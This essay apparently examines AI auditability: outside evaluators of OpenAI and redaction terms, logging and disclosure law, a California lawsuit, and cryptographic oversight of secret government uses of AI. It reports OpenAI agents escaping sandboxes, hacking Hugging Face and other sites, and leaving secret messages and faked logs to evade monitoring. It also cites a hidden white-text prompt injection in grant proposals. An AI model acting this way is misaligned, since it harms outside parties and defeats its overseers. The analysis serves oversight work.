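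| May the assessor disclose a redaction? | Yes, and explain its effect on the conclusions | Yes for major redactions, under OpenAI's stated practice | Yes for major redactions, under OpenAI's stated practice | Yes for major redactions, under OpenAI's stated practice |
| Who pays | Not reported | METR's policy is to take no payment | Not reported | Not reported |

Apollo published the most detailed terms, which thezvi quotes at length. It will write two reports, each describing its methods, its limits and the questions it couldn't assess. Apollo can include an employee's statement in a report only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

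Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring program was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If the records were missing, it could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a relevant statement. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company a say over evidence from its own staff.

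Critics focused on the assessors' access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

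Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR can, however, set its own priorities within the chosen training run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.

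OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It said assessors may ask to interview people who aren't on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. thezvi argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise, but welcomed its choice of assessors and its decision to let them in voluntarily.

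The critics are right about access, since an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to most colleagues. Apollo's publication terms are better than METR's were that summer, when OpenAI could redact anything non-public. But Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models OpenAI uses only internally. That limit matters because METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. thezvi also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

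Goodfire's role looks closer to a contractor's, because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

If work began immediately, Transluce would finish its first assessment around the end of December and Apollo would finish its first in mid-March 2027. Only their reports can show how OpenAI uses its power to redact.

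### How to check a redaction

The simplest safeguard is to mark every place where text was reworded or removed. In the Hugging Face report, readers can see where METR paraphrased a quotation or OpenAI removed a detail. The stated reason is usually intellectual property, and readers have to take OpenAI's word for it. One marked passage concerns how OpenAI trained and used the internal model, which is relevant to the first of the seven agreed questions.

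An evaluator can also state how much the gaps matter. METR and Redwood state at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. A gap that the report does mention may therefore still be important. METR says the missing details about crashes of the agents' machines weren't material, but it gives no such assurance about the internal model's training. The opening statement also covers only conclusions about the agreed questions.

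Such a sentence is informative because the evaluator can refuse to write it. If METR includes it in every report that warrants it, readers will notice when it's missing. In the monitoring project, METR and Redwood weren't free to disclose redactions, so readers could learn nothing from their silence. Contracts should therefore guarantee this freedom before the work starts, when neither side knows what the evaluator will find.

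To let someone else check its judgement, the evaluator could give a regulator the full text before the company sees a draft, and publish a cryptographic commitment to that text with a separate salt for each paragraph. The evaluator could later publish the unredacted paragraphs and their salts, so that the public could confirm nobody had reworded them, while the regulator could read the rest. Writing the full version would take no extra work in a case like the monitoring project, where OpenAI already had all 61 pages.

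The regulator's copy needs to be sealed before the company comments on the draft, or it won't show whether the tone was later softened. An early draft may also contain errors that the company rightly corrected, so the regulator would need the company's comments as well. The regulator's archive would attract thieves, but the greater drawback is that a company may show evaluators less if it knows a government will receive everything they write.

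A neutral arbiter could rule on passages that the company calls trade secrets and the evaluator calls essential. The arbiter would read the disputed text in confidence and could choose a compromise, such as a rounded number or a paraphrase. METR and OpenAI negotiated some such compromises, but OpenAI could always insist on redacting the text. If release required agreement from any two of the company, the evaluator and the arbiter, no single party could publish or block a passage.

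The arbiter would need a deadline, because if a disputed passage stayed secret until the ruling, the company would gain from every delay as the findings went out of date. But if the passage automatically became public at the deadline, a slow arbiter could expose a weakness that attackers might use. A sensible rule might be to publish disputed findings by default but withhold technical details until the company had fixed the fault. Someone also has to appoint and pay the arbiter, and if the company did both, it would have much the same influence over the arbiter as it has over an evaluator.

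These measures can reveal what a company removed from a report, but not a question the company refused to put in the contract or a criticism the evaluator never wrote down for fear of losing the next invitation. That fear will remain as long as the evaluator's access depends on being invited.

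## What must be recorded, shown or withheld by law?

An auditor with a legal right to see a company's records wouldn't need to worry about whether the company would invite it back. Legislators have rarely given private auditors this right. They have mostly required AI companies to keep some records, show some to a government and publish others, and have let the companies withhold much of the rest.

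### Six months of logs, from 2027

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most explicit logging rules. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used to evaluate job applicants or assess who can repay a loan. The bank's agent answers questions about accounts and disputes charges, so the rules probably don't cover it. They would if the bank also used it to score loan applications.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works. The provider decides most of what goes into the log. The article lists minimum entries only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. These entries include the times of each use and the identity of the staff who checked a match. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the customer to keep the logs they control for at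 least six months.

Article 12 doesn't mention hashes, witnesses or any other protection against rewriting. A bank could probably comply by keeping a file that its own staff can edit.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### What California gets to see

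California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, focuses on disclosure. It applies to "frontier developers", which California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as those that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The law places no duties on the bank or on a host that only runs someone else's model.

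| Document | Who writes it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed yearly; important changes published within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| Report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the day of release | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | State officials who need it |
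| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | State officials, who may pass it to other parts of government |
| Yearly summary of incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | From 2027 | Legislators and the governor, without company names |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The ordinary report gives the date, a short description of the incident, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's own use of the model.

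*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law under which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The verification looks weak, because SB 53 doesn't let officials inspect a model or question its engineers, and it imposes no general duty to keep logs. A large developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

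The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But the Attorney General needs evidence from inside the company to prove that a statement was false.

### Auditors the company can't refuse

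California's SB 1047 would have required leading AI companies to undergo an outside audit every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and its author, state senator Scott Wiener, left audits out of his later bill, SB 53. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audits might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

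KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first US law to require outside safety auditors. The yearly audits start in 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents: 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind ordinary chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand a developer's technical documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer complied, or if the Commission suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source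 code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These experts don't need the developer's consent, although the Commission still decides whom to send and when.

State laws may not last in their present form. A presidential executive order of 11 December 2025 discouraged states from regulating AI, in favour of one national policy. Under SB 53, California can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer can then follow the federal rule instead.

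### What companies and officials may hold back

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Showing it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement doesn't normally end that protection, so a company that objects to an audit on trade-secret grounds is usually worried about a leak. US federal law protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

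SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The rule covers only the developer's own documents, so it wouldn't have helped METR and Redwood with their monitoring report last summer.

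SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish a commitment to the passages it removes, so an investigator in year four might be unable to tell whether the developer had altered the stored text.

Officials must also withhold some information. California's incident reports are exempt from its public records law, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the statute. The yearly summary combines and anonymises the reports, so the public won't learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) noted on the news site CalMatters. There are so few frontier developers that even an anonymous account of one unusual incident could identify the company. The Office of Emergency Services may therefore have to leave out the details that would be most useful to other developers.

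Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires everyone who helps apply the Act, including outside experts, to protect source code and other trade secrets. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the harm from a theft, but nobody can then recheck the authority's conclusion unless the company provides the same files again. A retained hash of the originals would confirm that the files are the same.

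SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing covered safety staff for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't protect disclosures to nonprofit evaluators, so it would not have applied if one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had taken such a warning to METR.

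### Deletion promises and court orders

The GDPR can conflict with the logging rules, because its Article 5 allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for its stated purpose. Suppose a customer asks the bank to erase her conversations after two months, but the AI Act requires the bank to keep logs for six. Article 17 of the GDPR makes an exception for data that an organisation is legally obliged to keep, so the bank could refuse for the remaining four months. But it can't cite the logging rules as a legal obligation until they apply in December 2027.

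The AI Act requires a record of events but generally not the full text of every conversation, which limits the conflict. The bank could keep the time, the model version and a salted hash, and erase the text or destroy the key that decrypts it.

A court can override a company's promise to delete data. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and it wanted users' conversations as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. The order did not cover business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations. The general duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025.

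On 7 November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations suing it 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026.

OpenAI's offer resembled the targeted test over hidden data that Trask and colleagues recommend. OpenAI would have run the search itself, though, so its opponents would have had to trust the result. A neutral expert, or an enclave running a search program both sides had approved, might have given the newspapers their evidence without disclosing so many strangers' conversations. But the newspapers may have had good reason to look for altered or paraphrased passages that a fixed search would miss.

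### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell California about the July attack, because the law recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
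3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

The first definition covers the theft of a model's weights only if someone is hurt, even if the model is the most capable in the world. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

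At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Goyal and colleagues also see a gap, saying the law covers only death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

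The text is less clear than that. The exception applies only to the fourth definition and covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking skill. According to Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring. METR published its account of this on 26 August, after Snow had testified. The state could still reasonably argue that the deception didn't raise the risk of a disaster on the scale the law describes. The Office later said that SB 53 wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

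Whoever is right, the developer alone first decides whether an incident qualifies for reporting. If it concludes that the incident doesn't qualify, it files nothing, and the state never learns there was a decision to review. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that other companies' silence didn't mean they'd had none. By September, Meta had disclosed one too.

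The best argument for a narrow definition is that tests are supposed to provoke bad behaviour. If a developer had to report every model that misbehaved in a test, it might run fewer tests or gentler ones. A better criterion might be whether the model affected anyone outside the company. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants something close to this. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would probably cover the Hugging Face incident, but it might not cover the one Reuters uncovered in September, in which agents hijacked a German website, if they took nothing confidential. The passage Engadget quotes also doesn't mention reporting, and a developer could monitor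 carefully without telling anyone what it found.

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing created a public nuisance. Neither claim requires an incident that meets SB 53's definition.

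The complaint includes the strongest evidence yet that the reporting gap matters. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. A reporting duty would have changed little about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, well within 15 days of discovering it. But it could have made a large difference to the other incidents, and a state agency could easily have handled 80 short reports.

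IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that the figure counts cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but others look serious, such as one in which OpenAI's models allegedly took non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), though IBTimes UK dates it to October. His office says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions. NPR reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling and of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The complaint alleges a "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", as quoted in the Associated Press'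 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July, and said it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. OpenAI has published more about its failures than most of its competitors, so its objection has some force. If the companies that disclose the most are sued first, others may disclose less, which is a reason to require all of them to report.

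The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though the court could count differently. The other remedies could cost far more. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

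No court has ruled on any of this. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the judge to make OpenAI produce its incident records, and OpenAI can ask for limits on who reads them, as it did with the 20 million conversations.

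## How can a government use AI in secret and still answer for it?

A judge can order OpenAI to produce its incident records. But if an intelligence agency's AI system goes wrong, the records will probably be classified, and American courts largely defer to the executive branch on national security. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, makes this point in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, which explains why AI makes secret government harder to supervise.

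### An opaque model in a classified operation

The outer box in Deeks's phrase is classification, which hides an operation from the public and most officials. The inner box is the AI model, because its users and even its programmers generally can't tell why it made a particular recommendation. The US Defense Department already uses computer vision to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and possible targets. If the software picks out the wrong truck, the public may never hear about it, and even an investigator with every clearance may be unable to find out why.

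Deeks developed the argument in a 2025 book. Patel (2025) reviews the book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* and describes how the usual overseers fall short. Government lawyers struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know that officials used AI to produce an intelligence report, so they don't know which failures to investigate. People rarely sue over operations they don't know about, and courts have to wait for someone to bring a case, as Handrinos (2026) notes in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, an account of a lecture by Deeks.

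Most of Deeks's remedies adapt existing rules for secret operations. She wants Congress to pass a law, modelled on the one for covert action, requiring the president to approve high-risk uses of AI and agencies to report them to Congress. The law would also keep AI out of nuclear command and control. A joint committee with permanent staff would give Congress its own technical expertise, and an independent board with access to classified information would review AI programs. She also wants the military to explain publicly why it uses AI in its decisions and how it will comply with international law.

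Patel thinks reports to Congress would be an improvement, but doubts that the covert-action model fits. A covert operation is a distinct event that someone can report. An AI system that supports battlefield commanders may run around the clock, and Congress would have to decide which of its results matter. If the system makes 10,000 recommendations a day, a committee can't read them all. If the military reports only the harmful mistakes, the committee depends on the military to notice them.

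Patel also warns that public explanations could be boilerplate. She would rather have agencies release specific documents, and cites the secret court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance. Congress made the government review the court's most important opinions for release, and the public can now read parts of them. Patel suggests doing the same with the yearly inventories of high-impact AI systems that a presidential memorandum of October 2024 required.

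In September 2025, Georgetown law professor Martin Lederman asked the more basic question of whether a generally accurate AI system really differs from the secret methods agencies already use, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. Perhaps it doesn't, but someone outside the agency still has to establish that it is accurate. Lederman also said that intelligence officials now have to give the president the intelligence he wants or be fired, which prevents executive-branch lawyers from acting as a check. This is a serious problem for Deeks's plan because the quality of reports to Congress depends on the officials who write them.

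### Sealed orders on a public ledger

Cryptography can make overseers less dependent on officials' word. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a cryptographic system for overseeing court orders that require technology companies to give users' data to law enforcement. In 2016, Google alone received 27,850 requests from US agencies for data on 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal the orders to keep suspects from finding out, then forget to unseal them. Hardly anyone appeals, because the suspect doesn't know about the order, the company saves money by complying, and an agency that loses would rather not risk a precedent against it.

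In the proposed system, everyone involved writes to a public, append-only ledger:

1. The judge signs an order and posts a commitment to it, along with the date the seal expires.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order, for example that both name the same email address.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's ledger entry, supplies the data, and posts its own commitment and proof that it followed the order.
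4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open the order and can check it against the commitment.

Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016 and accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. With this ledger, the prosecutor would have needed a matching commitment from a real judge.

A proof that points to one order also reveals which judge approved the surveillance and when. The agency can instead prove that its request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders, without revealing which one. In tests on a single computer, proofs took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes to produce, and at most about a third of a second to check. Each was 287 bytes long, not counting the commitments it referred to.

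The courts can also publish national totals without showing one another their figures, through a method called secure multiparty computation. Suppose a judge has approved seven orders for data from Google. Her computer splits the seven into random-looking numbers that add up to seven, such as 52, −81 and 36, and sends each to a different appeals court. Each appeals court adds up the numbers it has received from all the judges, and these sums add up to the national total. Frankle and colleagues use twelve appeals courts, all of which would have to collude to learn one judge's figure.

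In a simulation with invented data, the appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges. Questions such as "How many courts issued more than ten orders for data from Google?" could take tens of minutes for a few hundred judges. Even that is fast enough for a report published once or twice a year. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, inspired the project with his criticism of secret orders. In a statement to MIT CSAIL (2018), the computer science laboratory behind the project, he called it a "proof of concept" and hoped that court administrators would adopt the idea.

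The ledger can't expose an agency and a company that secretly work together and post nothing. Frankle and colleagues rely on trial judges to catch this by asking for the ledger entries when prosecutors use the data as evidence. They also suggest using the system for the foreign-intelligence court, but much of the material collected under that court's orders never reaches a public trial, so trial judges would often have no chance to make this check.

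### From court orders to AI decisions

Suppose an intelligence agency has a court's permission to monitor certain accounts, and its AI model reads a million messages a day and flags 200 for analysts. The agency could cryptographically commit to the model and to every flag, then prove that each flagged message came from an approved account. It could publish monthly totals of the flags analysts rejected. An inspector general, the official who investigates an agency from within, could later open any case and know that nobody had altered its records.

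It is easy to construct a proof that two email addresses match, but many legal standards are harder to turn into a proof. A judge may ask whether a suspicion was reasonable or a search was proportionate, and there is no agreed formula for deciding either. The agency could prove that the approved model raised the flag, though such proofs still take a lot of computation for large models. Even then, the proof wouldn't show that the flag was correct.

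In the surveillance system, a judge, an agency and a company also each know about the same event, so if one of them leaves it off the ledger, another can report the omission. But when an agency runs its own model on its own data, no outsider knows it has done so. Someone independent would have to keep a second record, perhaps by running the gateway analysts use to reach the model.

### The same rule for everyone

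A citizen may also want to know whether officials applied the same rule to her as to everyone else. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, call this *procedural regularity*, and explain how an agency could prove it without publishing the rule or anyone's personal data. The agency makes three commitments:

```
A = the decision rule
B = the facts of one person's case
C = the decision in that case
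```

A zero-knowledge proof then shows that applying A to B gives C. If A is the same in every case, the agency used one rule throughout. The agency also has to publish A before it sees the cases. Otherwise, a corrupt tax office could choose whom to audit and then write a rule that selects them.

Kroll and colleagues apply this to the US diversity visa lottery, which offers 50,000 immigrant visas a year. In some countries, winners risk reprisals from people who think the visa was a reward for secretly helping the US government. The State Department can't publish the applications, because applicants don't want others to know they applied. Publishing the software wouldn't let anyone check the draw either, because it takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can rerun the draw and get the same result.

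The proposed remedy is to generate all the random numbers from one starting number, called a seed, so that the draw can be repeated. But an official who can choose the seed could secretly try many and keep one that favours a friend. If the friend has a 1% chance in an honest draw, trying 100 seeds gives the official about a 63% chance of finding one that makes the friend win. Kroll and colleagues would therefore combine a number from a public ceremony, a number the State Department committed to earlier, and details of each application. The Department could still enter invented applicants and give their places to people it favoured, which is harder to rule out.

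Congress wrote the rules of the visa lottery, so an auditor can compare the software with the law. A machine-learning system derives its rule from examples, and nobody has written that rule down in a form a lawyer could read. The agency can prove that it used the same model for everyone, but that model could still be unfair. To prove more, officials must first define the property they want the model to have. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a credit score that would stay the same if the person's recorded gender were reversed. Even consistency is difficult for a system that learns from each decision, because its rule can change from one applicant to the next.

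### Scoring a grant application

Suppose a national science foundation uses a language model to score research proposals before a human panel chooses the winners. Under the design in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the foundation publishes hashes of the approved model, scoring guide and instructions in a transparency log when it adopts them. It then produces a signed record for each proposal.

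The foundation first hashes the file as the applicant sent it, then removes anything a human reader wouldn't see, such as an instruction to award full marks written in white on a white background. It records what it found suspicious and hashes the cleaned text. The model scores that text inside an enclave, which signs a bundle containing the hashes, the attestation, the time and the model's full assessment. The bundle goes to an independent auditor, who handles applicants' appeals.

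| Applicant's question | What the bundle can show |
|---|---|
| Did the model score the proposal I sent? | The hash of her own copy should match. The auditor can repeat the cleaning to check that nothing else disappeared. |
| Did the foundation use the approved model and scoring guide? | Yes, if the attestation matches the published hashes |
| Did anyone change the model's scores afterwards? | A change would invalidate the signature |
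| Was the scoring guide fair? | Nothing |
| Why did the panel reject me? | Only what the model told the panel, which makes its own decision |

The applicant never sees the model's weights, the detailed scoring guide or the model's intermediate reasoning. If she knew that the guide gave two points for naming an industrial partner, she would name one even if her project didn't need one. Soon every applicant would do the same, and the points would no longer identify better projects. With a copy of the model and the guide, she could also score hundreds of drafts and submit the highest-scoring one.

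Secrecy makes this kind of gaming harder, but applicants can still learn from results. A consultant who prepares 200 applications could compare the score reports and work out what raises a score. If the foundation uses a popular commercial model, applicants can practise on it. The published hash of the scoring guide would also let anyone confirm that a leaked copy was genuine, unless the foundation added a salt. Applicants can also fairly expect to know what a public body is judging them on, so the foundation should at least publish its broad criteria.

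A valid signature doesn't rule out favouritism either. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so an official could score a friend's proposal five times and keep the best result. The foundation could prevent this by fixing the seed in advance, as in the visa lottery, and numbering every run. The foundation would also have a conflict of interest if it alone maintained the list of approved versions, so the paper recommends giving that job to an independent body. The design is still a proposal, with no prototype or measured costs.

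### What a military model's provider can see

Deeks lists technology companies among the additional checks on secret government, because agencies need their products and the companies can sometimes see how officials use them. Patel doubts that the companies will restrain anyone, because they have promoted AI as a national security necessity and may be careless or untruthful about their training data or refuse to share it with the government. Deeks has also become more pessimistic. According to Virginia Law Weekly, she told the 2025 panel that companies seemed less interested in the ethics of technology than when she began her book.

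How much a provider can see depends mainly on where the model runs. If a defence ministry sends its prompts to the provider's own servers, the provider can scan them for forbidden uses. If the ministry runs a copy on a classified network with no outside connection, the provider can see only what the ministry allows. The contract could give access to some of the provider's staff who hold security clearances, but they couldn't tell the public what they saw, and they might not be able to tell their own managers.

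A provider whose contract forbids, say, mass surveillance of citizens can argue that the ban does little good if it can't check compliance, and that the public will blame it for any breach. The ministry can reply that its prompts may reveal targets and plans, and that spies might find the provider easier to break into than a classified network. It can also argue that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide which lawful operations go ahead. That last argument is persuasive if a court or legislature really supervises the ministry, but much less so if those overseers can't see inside either of Deeks's boxes.

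The provider and the ministry could agree to run the provider's monitoring software inside the classified network, with attestation to show that nobody had replaced it. The software would need to send its alerts to someone other than the unit that triggered them. Otherwise the ministry would be investigating itself, like a dishonest business customer. An inspector general or a board like the one Deeks proposes could read the full conversation. The provider could receive a signed monthly total of alerts and how the investigators resolved them, so it could judge whether its ban was having any effect without being able to identify an operation. A ministry might still refuse, since even a sudden rise in the total could hint at a new campaign.

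### Checking a rival's computers

Rival states have even less reason to trust each other. Suppose two of them agree not to use their civilian data centres for military AI. Each wants to inspect the other's machines, but neither will let a foreign inspector read what is on them.

Arms-control specialists faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. A radiation detector can help confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, but the full reading could reveal how the weapon is built. Engineers therefore put a device called an *information barrier* between the detector and the inspector. It compares the reading with agreed limits and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices between 1996 and 2002 and demonstrated prototypes, but never put them into regular use.

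Both sides have to trust the device. The host worries that it might secretly transmit the reading, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. One solution is to build ten identical devices, let the inspector choose one to use, and take the others apart. If the host has rigged one of the ten, the inspector has only a 10% chance of picking it. Checking devices this way is much harder with AI chips, which have billions of components too small to see.

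Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that computing has an advantage over human inspection because both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it reports only the agreed result, whereas an inspector remembers what she sees. He says companies and governments could already use confidential computing this way for commercial models, but thinks it would be foolhardy to rely on today's enclaves to protect state secrets from a determined attack by the United States or China. The forged attestations of October 2025 support his caution, because a state inspecting a rival's data centre would be relying on hardware in the rival's possession.

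He proposes adding a neutral data centre that both states guard. While a state runs its AI systems at home, its machines publish commitments to their work. Later the state brings the data to the neutral site, where computers check it against the commitments, run the other state's tests and report only whether the work followed the rules. The tests can stay secret too, so that a state can't train its model to pass them.

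If a state owns a data centre that it never declared, however, that site publishes no commitments and the neutral centre has nothing to check. The other state would have to find the site by older means, such as satellite images, electricity use or informants. The machines at the declared sites also have to produce commitments that the other state trusts, even though the owner has every opportunity to tamper with the machines.

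Harack expects a full system to need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. He cites the trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI institute as evidence that the basic method works, and says others could apply it at scale today. But that trial protected only public stand-ins for secrets, so nobody had a reason to attack it. The later trial with Google's Gemini model is better evidence, though it protected commercial secrets and the parties were cooperating.

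The politics may take longer than the engineering. According to Handrinos, Deeks doubts that states will agree to limits they can't easily enforce, and expects more from domestic oversight. Patel is more patient, pointing out that after the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the United Nations took 18 years to approve a binding covenant on civil and political rights, which took another ten to come into force.

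## Which misuse does auditability catch, and which does it miss?

Auditability can detect misuse, deter people who expect to be caught, establish who was responsible, and help repair the harm by showing what the wrongdoer took or changed. Detection alone does not undo a violation. If tests at a neutral data centre reveal to one state that another has trained a forbidden model, the model still exists. How well auditability achieves each of these four effects depends heavily on who the wrongdoer is.

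| Wrongdoer | Deterring | Detecting | Finding who did it | Repairing the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer | Works on companies with a contract to lose, less on thieves with stolen logins | Good for one blatant request, poor for a plan spread over many accounts | Leads to an account, not always a person | The provider can close the account, but the victims are elsewhere |
| An employee of the provider | Strong if every access carries the employee's name | Good unless the employee avoids the logged route | Usually a named person | The provider can tell customers which records the employee opened |
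| The provider | Weak while it controls the records | Depends on victims, staff, courts or auditors | Easy to name the company, hard to name the manager | Courts can order payments and changes |
| An AI agent exceeding its instructions | Unpredictable | Good if someone reads the records in time | Usually an exact run of an exact model | The record lists what the agent touched, unless the agent altered it |
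| The auditor | Depends on contracts and reputation | Poor unless someone else logs the auditor's work | Good if each auditor has a separate login | Nobody can take back a leaked secret |

Tracing a request to an account can implicate the wrong person. If a thief uses a bank employee's login to ask for an attack script, her name appears in the log, and she needs other evidence, such as the IP address the request came from, to clear herself. An engineer at the provider will probably leave his neighbour's chats alone if he knows that opening a conversation creates a permanent log entry, unless he can copy them from an unmonitored backup.

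### Nine days, 55 days, three months

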